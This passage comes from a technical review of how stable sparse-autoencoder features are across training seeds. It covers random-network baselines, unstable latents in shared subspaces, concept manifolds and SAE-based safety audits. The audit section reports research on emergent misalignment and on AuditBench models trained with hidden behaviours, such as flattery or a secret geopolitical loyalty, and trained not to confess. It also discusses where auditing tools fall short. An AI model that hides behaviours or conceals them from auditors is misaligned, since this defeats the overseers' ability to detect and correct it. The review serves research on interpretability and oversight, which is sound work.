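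A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the latent fired on the marked tokens in a passage. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores for the trained and random networks were close at every model size, and SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

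For Pythia-6.9B, the paper also lists 16 individual latents per network, two from each of eight layers. The table gives their average scores and their token entropy, which is zero if a latent fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens.

| Network | Score, all layers | Score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
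| Random, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Trained, noise as input | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Sixteen latents are too few to rank the first four networks, but all four score far above the noise control. In the later layers, the random networks score higher than the trained network, probably because their latents are simpler. One latent in layer 28 of a random network fires only on "&" and scores a perfect 1.00. A latent in the same layer of the trained network has five examples that all mention Procter & Gamble, but its explanation describes fragments of words, and it scores 0.71.

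Token entropy alone can't identify the trained network either, since noise gives the same value. The two measures work better together, because only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their explanations. One of these, in layer 16, fires mostly on house numbers in European addresses and scores 0.96. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, but they recommend that researchers routinely compare their scores with those from randomised networks.

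### Structure that survives random weights

Part of the explanation is that random weights don't destroy the structure of the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of true features, x = Dz + ε, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The feature strengths z stay the same, and only the directions change. Heap and colleagues use this to explain why a random network might still have interpretable latents, but it also matters for seed stability. A random square matrix W is almost always invertible, so it never maps two different inputs to the same output. If the true dictionary D meets Hillar and Sommer's spark condition, then WD does too. With enough data and no noise, ideal runs must therefore agree on the output features just as they would on the input features.

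For example, let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) be two features that never occur together, and let the matrix W map them to (2, 0) and (1, 1). All the activations still lie on two lines. Every ideal SAE with two latents, one active at a time, learns those lines, so both latents have a reappearance probability of 1 even though the layer is untrained.

The network may also add structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed sparse synthetic data through a small random network with a nonlinearity, the points gathered more tightly along the feature directions. They also passed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features, through a random network, and an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output from the sparse data. They leave open whether the text or the architecture matters more in a transformer. In either case, SAEs trained with different seeds would be trained on the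 same structure, so they could find the same features in a random network.

### Stability on a random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialised one, then compared how many latents were stable across seeds over a wide range of match thresholds. Their curves show that a large share of latents stayed stable on the trained network. On the random network, the stable share was much smaller and most latents were unstable. At the usual threshold of 0.7, their tables list the trained network's stable share as 52% in one experiment and 45% in another with apparently the same settings.

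Latents from the random network could still get high explanation scores. This part of the experiment is weaker than Heap and colleagues' version. The score is the share of correct answers on 14 passages, and judging by the paper's description, 12 of them were probably chosen because the latent fires on them, so always answering "yes" would score 0.86.

The stability result is more informative because the random network gives a low baseline, unlike the structureless data in cancer genomics, which could produce very stable clusters. The text, GPT-2's architecture and the SAE's training do not by themselves produce a stable share close to 50%. If an auditor analysed a model whose weights had loaded incorrectly, the explanations might look normal, but the low stability would be a warning.

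A random network's activations can contain patterns even when stability is low. The latent for "&", for example, reflects a perfectly regular one. A more likely reason for low stability than a lack of patterns is that many different dictionaries describe a random network about equally well. Suppose each activation depended only on the current token, and each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens activated 64 latents. Each of the 16,384 latents would then fire on an average of 196 tokens. In a random network, the vectors for different tokens are unrelated, so no way of grouping them is much better than another. One of the latents that Heap and colleagues list fires on both "audio" and "laid", and another run could easily pair "audio" with something else. Training gives related words similar vectors, which would favour the same groups in every run.

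If this is right, the collapse depends partly on the SAE's settings. Researchers could test it by giving the random network's SAE more latents and letting fewer of them fire at once. Agreement should then rise, because each latent would fire on fewer tokens.

The result may also depend on the kind of random network. Heap and colleagues found that random networks with weights as large as the trained model's resembled that model more closely than networks with their initial weights did, especially among the larger models. Keeping the trained embeddings would preserve the similarity between related words. A GPT-2 with its initial weights has neither property, so it is probably the easiest of the three kinds to tell from a trained network. Repeating the stability test on the other two would show how much of the difference comes from the embeddings and how much from what the layers learned.

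### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network unchanged and restricted the SAE. They trained one version with its decoder vectors frozen at random values and another with its encoder vectors frozen. In a third, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

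| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as a positive review, from the single most useful latent. Guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance. They also scored explanations, where chance is again 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best restricted one 0.87.

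The conclusion that the restricted SAEs match the trained one relies on picking the best restricted version for each test. No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every test. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds per setting, the significance tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest.

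The editing test also has a high baseline score. To make a model place Paris in Japan, researchers replace some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score averages how often this changes the country and how often it leaves other facts alone, such as the language spoken in Paris. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. These similar scores show only that neither SAE edits well. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scored well above 0.5, only the SAE whose decoder could move matched it.

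That decoder is also less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction lets each vector turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature that was at right angles to the starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random vector has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but a latent can be useful without being that close. Their stricter limit of 0.95 is better evidence, because the SAE still scored 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for probing when its vectors could reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with a feature that started at right angles.

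A seed-stability test should easily detect all the SAEs with restricted decoders, although Korznikov and colleagues did not compare latents across seeds. If two latents with unrelated starting directions turn as far as they can towards the same feature, their similarity is only 0.6² = 0.36. With fully frozen decoders, the best matches between two uniformly random dictionaries would be around 0.10. Both values are far below the threshold of 0.7. The test works only if each run draws its own random vectors, unlike the archetypal runs, which shared a starting dictionary.

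The decoder of an ordinary SAE can also stay close to its random initialization for much of training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder vectors had barely turned from their initial directions. This fits Liu's finding that reconstruction settles well before seeds agree.

Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test had already shown that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery, since only TopK recovered more than a tenth of the true features. They found the same on the SynthSAEBench data. With 100 active latents, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for TopK.

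On Gemma, restricted TopK SAEs again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of their simple synthetic data. But if the benchmarks can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a nearly random one, they can't show that TopK has lost its advantage. Chanin's audit supports this objection. It found that even the better metrics in the same benchmark suite were noisy and often failed to separate SAEs from different stages of training.

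### Stable features that the network ignores

Seed stability can't show whether a network uses a feature. If we replaced the weights of every layer after layer 7 in the trained GPT-2 with random numbers, the activations at layer 7 would stay exactly the same, because they depend only on the earlier layers. SAEs trained on those activations with the same seeds would also be the same, with the same stable latents, even though the later layers could no longer do anything sensible with those features. Training with more seeds wouldn't reveal the change, because the SAE's loss doesn't depend on the later layers.

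An ordinary trained network may still be more likely to use stable latents than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random groups of stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions more than removing larger groups of unstable ones. But this result is an average over groups, so a particular stable latent may have no effect.

Using the random network to estimate how many stable latents merely reflect the text would also probably give too low a number. Suppose 5% of latents were stable on the random network and 50% on the trained one. Concluding that only a tenth of the trained network's stable latents come from the text alone would assume that text patterns are no easier to recover from the trained network. That is probably false, because training can give "&" a distinctive embedding that every SAE finds, even if no layer after the seventh responds to it.

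Researchers could test which latents need a trained network by running the same text through both networks and checking whether a latent in the random one fires in the same places. Comparing decoder vectors would not work, because the two networks represent the same token with different directions. A match for the "&" latent would show that the pattern can arise without training. The trained GPT-2 could still use it, since the symbol helps to predict "Gamble" after "Procter &".

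Testing whether a trained network uses a latent requires intervening on the network. Researchers can subtract the latent's contribution wherever it fires and measure how the predictions change. They also need to subtract a random vector of the same size in the same places, because any sufficiently large change to the activations can disturb the output. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing benchmark, a training procedure chooses which of thousands of latents to swap, and it succeeded even with a dictionary held near its random start. A successful swap shows that the chosen latents together carry the information, but any one of them might be unnecessary, which is a reason to test latents one at a time.

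## Unstable features inside stable subspaces

Researchers also doubt that a latent is real when it doesn't reappear in new runs. But a latent can fail to reappear even when every run has found the same structure, because many different sets of directions may describe that structure equally well.

### A plane with no preferred directions

Suppose part of a model's activations fills a plane evenly in every direction around the origin. Latents can't fire with negative strength, so an SAE without biases needs at least three directions to rebuild every point. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough. A point at 60 degrees, for example, is the sum of the first two. Rotating all three by the same angle gives a new dictionary that rebuilds the data just as accurately and, on average, just as sparsely. The loss therefore has no unique minimum, and each run can end at a different rotation.

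The chance that a latent has a match in a new run then depends on how closely the directions are spaced. With three evenly spaced directions, the nearest one in a new run is at most 60 degrees away, and every angle from 0 to 60 is equally likely. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so a latent has a match in 45.6 / 60 = 76% of new runs. With four evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is at most 45 degrees away, so a latent always has a match.

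| Directions in the plane | Largest angle to the nearest one | Average cosine with the nearest one | Matches at 0.7 | Matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.83 | 76% | 43% |
| 4 | 45° | 0.90 | 100% | 57% |
| 10 | 18° | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |

The plane is equally real in all three rows, and no direction in it is special. But if a latent counts as stable when it has a match in at least 95% of runs, the directions in the set of three are unstable and those in the set of four are stable. Raising the similarity threshold for a match to 0.9 makes the set of four unstable too, but the set of ten still passes.

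Matches quickly become rare as the subspace gains dimensions. If each run has 40 latents that point in random directions within the same 20-dimensional subspace, the chance that a given latent has a match in a new run is below 1%. Almost every latent would then count as unstable, even though every run contains the same subspace.

This freedom depends on the data as well as the SAE. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that an SAE's only exact symmetries are reordering and rescaling its latents. But some approximate freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together.

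### What unstable latents do in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces in their 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. About half of the latents were stable, and about 10% were unstable.

They first measured how much each kind contributes. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed N random stable latents in one condition and 4N random unstable ones in the other, repeating this ten times for each N. At the average firing rates, the unstable groups fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing them still reduced the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable latents reduced it much more. GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Part of the difference may arise because more of the stable latents fire very strongly.

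Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues searched for certain words in the automatic explanations that scored above 0.7. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. A typical unstable latent fires on "Tor" at the start of words, and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 of them into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

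Some unstable latents combine fragments that have little in common. One fires on words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". It resembles the latent for "audio" and "laid" in a random network, and may have the same cause. If so, the fragments are real patterns in the text, but their grouping arose by chance in one run.

Directions that seldom recur can still help an SAE reconstruct activations. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the directions that recurred most often across several runs. In the example they show, every direction started with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more. After brief further training, some latents moved to directions with lower probabilities. The researchers take this as a sign that such directions can be useful and are not merely random artefacts.

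### Where unstable latents lie

If unstable latents come from a shared subspace, their decoder vectors should spread over fewer directions than those of stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. They arranged the decoder vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values σₖ, which describe how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With pₖ = σₖ / Σσ, the effective rank is

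ER = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, while a single dominant singular value gives an effective rank close to 1. The researchers compared sets of equal size because a larger set can cover more directions.

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.01 | 0.59 | about 450 |
| at most 0.05 | 0.65 | about 500 |
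| at least 0.95 | 0.81 | about 620 |
| at least 0.99 | 0.80 | about 620 |

Unstable latents are thus more concentrated than stable ones, but the region they occupy still covers more than half of the activation space's dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether this region is the same in every run. They took the r directions along which one run's unstable vectors spread most, and measured the share of the squared length of another run's unstable vectors that lies in the space spanned by those directions. The share was almost as high as for the run the directions came from.

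This result is hard to interpret because the subspace is large. A random subspace with r dimensions contains, on average, r/768 of the squared length of a random vector, which is half for r = 384 and 65% for r = 500. The paper doesn't give this baseline for GPT-2. A more demanding comparison would use the main directions of the stable latents. If those directions captured another run's unstable vectors equally well, the shared subspace would have little to do with instability.

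A classifier gives clearer evidence that unstable latents occupy a distinctive region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell unstable latents from all others by their decoder vectors alone, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score there was about 0.7, almost as high as on the run it was trained on. (F1 combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that the classifier flags.) Flagging every latent as unstable would score about 0.2.

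Yet directions spread evenly around a plane would not by themselves explain the logistic regression's success, because they average to zero and a logistic regression works best when two groups have different averages. Its success suggests that the unstable latents, or the stable ones, lean towards one side of the activation space in every run. That lean is reproducible, but it does not mean that the unstable latents are alternative descriptions of the same subspace.

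The researchers say that the exact sets of stable and unstable latents depend on the thresholds they chose, but that the main trends hold when those thresholds change. They describe the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce instability, and don't claim to have shown that it explains every unstable latent.

### Twenty true features in one plane

To show that the mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional data from 100 true features. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds.

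The eighty unrestricted features had close matches in nearly every run. The twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and the latents assigned to them were much less accurate. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not apply here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition.

This is a direct counterexample to the claim that a feature must recur to be real. All twenty features generated the data, so they are real in the second of the three senses, but retraining seldom reproduces them. The researchers selected activations on which just one unstable latent fired, took the SAE's reconstruction error, and added back that latent's contribution. If the SAE has handled the other features correctly, the result is a true feature from the plane. Clustering these results with K-means gave directions much closer to the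 true ones, so the data contained enough information to find the features approximately, although the method required knowing in advance that there were twenty. Retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve reconstruction, which suggests that minimizing the SAE's loss does little to steer training toward the true features.

But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. Two random directions in a plane match about 25% of the time at the usual threshold. If each run had twenty latents pointing in random directions within the plane, a latent would match at least one latent in another run more than 99% of the time. Many of the latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or go unused. Consistent with this, the subspaces that different runs learned for these features were clearly more similar than random ones, but not identical. The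 25% reappearance rate is also well above the 5% limit for unstable latents on GPT-2, so the synthetic features show a milder form of instability.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Planes are a simple case of a more general problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which are curves or surfaces along which a concept varies. In Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week form a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface.

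An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane, or tile it with latents that each respond to a short arc. In both cases, different sets of latents would work, since the latents can span the plane from different directions and the arcs can start in different places. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may therefore produce "different but equally valid decompositions". Training may also favour more tiles than necessary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering it with more latents that each fire less often.

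Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's layer 19 and found a mixture of the two solutions, which they call dilution. To describe a concept well, they needed many more latents than the concept has dimensions. Among the latents that represented years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade.

The researchers also compared the SAEs with one another. Decoder vectors aligned only weakly, but on activations from a single concept, the latents' firing patterns aligned strongly. They conclude that SAEs preserve the shape of a concept even when their individual latents differ. The SAEs differed in type and in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. The agreement is also partly inevitable because, as the researchers note, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Two SAEs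 that both reconstruct the weekday circle accurately will agree on its shape, whether or not either has a group of latents devoted to weekdays.

The weekday circle may leave less freedom than an evenly filled plane, because activations seem to gather at seven points on it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for the seven days. When they moved an early-layer activation along the curve at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. In almost 33,000 passages of ordinary text, the activations clustered around the seven days and rarely fell between them.

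Gupta and colleagues also checked whether those spaces represent the time of day. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but an equally large change outside the circle's plane, based on the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Bhalla and colleagues had seen smooth changes in output when moving between days, but at layer 19. Layer depth may explain some of the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes near the end of the model.

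If activations fill a circle evenly, every rotation of the latents is equally good, so runs with different seeds may learn different latents. If the activations form seven tight groups and the SAE has a latent for each, one arrangement is better than the rest, and the runs could agree on all seven latents. An unstable colour latent may therefore need a different explanation from an unstable weekday latent.

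### Finding circles by clustering latents

The weekday circle is also the best-known clustered feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) by grouping latents whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. They reasoned that if a circle needs many overlapping latents, those latents should end up in one group.

For Mistral 7B, they linked each of an SAE's 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Each set of latents that remained connected became a cluster, giving about 2,700 in total. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which divides a similarity network into a preset number of groups, here 1,000. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster's latents at a time and plotted the result along its main directions of variation. Days and months appeared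 in order around circles in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

A circle in a plot could still be a combination of simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as features for different dog breeds. They scored how close each GPT-2 cluster came to either case. Of the 1,000 clusters, those for days, years and months ranked as the 9th, 15th and 28th least reducible. Many clusters that ranked near them had no obvious meaning.

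The strongest evidence that the circles are real comes from interventions. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. It also worked at layer 6, where the fitted plane from layer 8 had no effect.

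A clustered feature can therefore be real in the strongest of the three senses, which is that the network uses it in its computation. The circle alone doesn't establish this, because GPT-2 also has a clear weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

Engels and colleagues varied the clustering settings for a single Mistral SAE and found that the weekday cluster existed over a middle range of cosine thresholds. Below that range, all the latents merged into one cluster, and above it each latent stood alone. This tests how sensitive the clustering is to its settings, but not whether the clusters reappear across seeds, because every test used the same dictionary.

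The method could also produce different clusters from two runs that represent the same plane. Three evenly spaced directions have cosines of −0.5 with one another, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave them in separate clusters. Ten evenly spaced directions have cosines of 0.81 with their neighbours, so the same threshold would join them. A cluster could therefore disappear just because a new run uses fewer latents for the plane.

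Grouping latents by when they fire may avoid this problem. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the top three latents for each of three concepts. Decoder cosine failed to separate the concepts. Two measures based on which latents tend to fire together or separately worked best. Nine latents is a small sample, but the plane example gives the same reason to distrust cosine.

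### Comparing groups across seeds

A cross-seed test for groups has to specify what should stay the same. One option is the subspace that the group's decoder vectors span. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two r-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Two runs that describe the same plane have an overlap of 1 at any rotation, even if their latents don't match. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by r/d on average. In GPT-2, this is 0.003 for a plane but 0.65 for a 500-dimensional subspace. High overlap is therefore strong evidence of agreement for a small group and much weaker evidence for a set as large as all of a dictionary's unstable latents.

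Another option is to add up what a group contributes to each activation and compare these sums across runs. This also checks whether the groups fire on the same inputs, which subspace overlap ignores. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* takes a related approach. It weights each latent by how strongly it fires, then assigns the weight in one dictionary to latents in the other so that the total dissimilarity is as small as possible. A latent can divide its weight among several others, so the method can match a feature that one run represents with one latent and another run with three. For two groups chosen in advance, it gives the fraction of one group's weight that goes to the other, with a confidence interval. One could apply this to weekday clusters from different runs, but the paper's own experiments chose groups by how strongly their latents fire.

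The choice of groups can make agreement too easy. If researchers pick the latents in each run that best describe weekdays, both groups will tend to span the weekday plane because they were selected for it. A fairer test would find the groups in each run separately, without using a known concept, and compare their agreement with that of random groups of similar size and firing frequency. It should also include principal component analysis as a comparison, because the directions in which activations vary strongly are the same for every seed and can be found without training an SAE.

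Even a good test of whether subspaces match supports a weaker claim than a match between latents. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the SAE learned A and A + B instead of the true features A and B. Both pairs span the same plane, so the test would correctly confirm the plane but could not show that the latent A + B is wrong. The test also gives no reason to trust the label of any individual latent in the group.

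Some meaningful but unstable latents do not belong to a subspace that recurs. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared latents from a model that predicts protein structures with a database of known protein sites. Four latents fired on amino acids that bind zinc, and a fifth fired on a histidine in a short sequence found in many kinases, a family of enzymes. The fifth fired 114 times as often at these sites as on histidines in general. Yet the average cosine between each of the five latents and its partners in two other runs was only 0.21 to 0.41.

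Jedryszek and Crook then tested whether the other runs contained the same subspaces in a different form. The five latents had an average subspace stability of 0.13, which was no higher than for latents without a recognisable pattern. The average for latents that detect particular amino acids was 0.36. Five latents are too few for a general conclusion, and grouping them differently might change the result. The test also can't show whether the model uses these latents. But their link to known protein sites doesn't depend on the seed, so failing to match across runs or failing the subspace test isn't a good reason to dismiss them as noise.

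## An audit that keeps only recurring features

A filter that keeps only recurring latents would have discarded the four zinc latents and the kinase latent. In a safety audit, it could discard the one latent that points to a dangerous behaviour. Suppose an auditor suspects that a language model favours one government only when users ask about a particular border dispute. The auditor trains five SAEs with different seeds and examines only latents that have a match in all five.

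### How auditors have used SAEs

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause of a much broader behaviour. They trained GPT-4o further on bad advice in one narrow field, and the resulting models also misbehaved in other fields, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, one model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

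To find latents behind this change, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured how much each latent's average activation rose on 44 test prompts after the harmful training, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Adding one of them made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

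None of these steps involves a second SAE. The team ranked the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models, which is a kind of recurrence, but used the same dictionary for all nine. The ranking shows that a latent responds to misalignment in several models, but not that a retrained SAE would contain it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search in four other models. Further training changed the activity of only 7–27% of the latents. The researchers read the explanations of those that changed most and chose about 30 per model for steering, including latents for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

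The researchers in these two projects knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find misbehaviour without knowing what it was. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. An SAE helped the agent little with any type of target.

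The SAE tool listed the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 general prompts and left out tokens whose latents had no common theme. General prompts may never mention the border dispute, so the relevant latent might not fire under any seed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes had useful evidence from a tool but struggled to separate it from noise.

In all three projects, the researchers selected latents by activity, meaning or effect, without using seed agreement. An auditor with too many leads might well want to add that criterion, especially since Gerasimov and colleagues recommend seed stability as a filter.

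### One rare feature and five runs

Suppose the model has a feature for the hidden behaviour, and each run learns a matching latent with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of five runs learns one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Multiplying is justified because the seeds are independent and the 0.2 already reflects everything the runs share.

The auditor can keep the union, which contains every latent found in any run, or the intersection, which contains only those found in all runs. The union includes more false leads. Suppose each run produces 50 latents that look suspicious but appear in no other run. Another 20 false leads come from something all the runs share, such as a correlation in the training text, and each has a 0.95 probability of appearing in any given run.

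| The auditor keeps latents found in | Chance of keeping the rare feature | Expected false leads |
|---|---|---|
| at least one run | 67% | 270 |
| at least two runs | 26% | 20 |
| at least three runs | 6% | 20 |
| at least four runs | 0.7% | 20 |
| all five runs | 0.03% | 15 |

The intersection removes all 250 one-off false leads but keeps most of the shared ones. The auditor ends up with about 15 latents that recur in every run but almost certainly have nothing to do with the behaviour. Requiring a latent to appear in at least two runs removes the same 250 false leads and keeps the rare feature much more often, but still misses it about three times out of four.

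Training more SAEs widens the gap between the union and the intersection. With ten runs, the union contains the rare feature 89% of the time, while the intersection contains it about once in ten million audits. It takes 14 runs for the union to reach 95%, and by then the union also contains about 720 false leads.

Whether the union is worth using despite this drawback depends on how easily the auditor can test a lead. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 candidates, so 270 would be manageable for a similar automated test. If the test wrongly passed 1% of false leads, about three false leads would remain. The agent in *AuditBench*, by contrast, had to settle on ten guesses and was already struggling with noise, so an unsorted list of 270 latents would probably have made its task harder.

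Sorting the list by recurrence would not help, because the auditor would examine the 20 shared false leads before reaching the rare feature. The auditor would do better to sort the latents by how much more they fire when the suspected behaviour occurs. This requires examples of the behaviour, or at least of situations that might trigger it.

### Average loss and rare behaviour

An auditor who discards unstable latents may lose more than their small average effect on the model suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues measured that average on ordinary text, after removing random groups of latents from GPT-2's dictionaries. A rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to such an average, even if its effect is large when it occurs.

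For example, suppose the auditor's latent fires on one token in a million, and removing it raises the prediction loss by 2 on each of those tokens. The average loss then rises by 0.000002. Stable latents in GPT-2 fire on 0.44% of tokens on average. If removing a latent that fires that often raised the loss by only 0.01 each time, the average loss would rise by 0.000044, which is 22 times as much. If the test text never mentions the border dispute, removing the auditor's latent has no measured effect.

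The reply is still right about most unstable latents. Many of them respond to fragments of words, so one chosen at random is unlikely to help an audit. A stability filter may also do less harm when the behaviour is broad. The toxic persona latent was active in all the emergently misaligned models, and a feature that is common in the SAE's training data is more likely to recur. The filter is most dangerous when the behaviour has a narrow trigger, because the training data may then contain few examples of it.

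In their discussion of ethics, Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores may favour common patterns over "rare but socially or ethically significant features". Their examples include features for minority groups, for languages with little training text, and for infrequent behaviours. Researchers might overlook or discount such features because they recur less reliably. Song and colleagues also note that inconsistent features can still be useful for exploration, which is what an auditor does at the start of a search.

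Models with planted behaviours would allow a direct test of the filter. Researchers could train several SAEs on each *AuditBench* model, find the latents whose removal weakens the planted behaviour, and count how many recur across seeds. Comparing behaviours that appear in most answers with those that need a specific trigger would show whether the filter discards a larger share of these latents when the behaviour is rare.

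### Changing the training data

The auditor's five runs also share their training data, and if those data lack the behaviour, adding seeds can't make up for it. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on text from GPT-4o's original training because they hypothesized that the important representations form at that stage. That choice worked for emergent misalignment. But if later training had created a new direction for the behaviour, an SAE trained on the earlier data might have had no latent for it, whatever its seed.

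The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule:

| Model | SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
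|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Reconstruction quality barely reflected these differences. One measure of it scores how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, where 1 means as well as the original model. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million lowered this score by only 0.007 on average.

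The runs probably shared their starting weights, which would make the low overlaps more striking. The paper lists three matched pairs of latents from two ReLU SAEs, and in two of the pairs both latents have the same index. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. If the starting weights were shared, changing the seed as well would probably reduce the overlap further.

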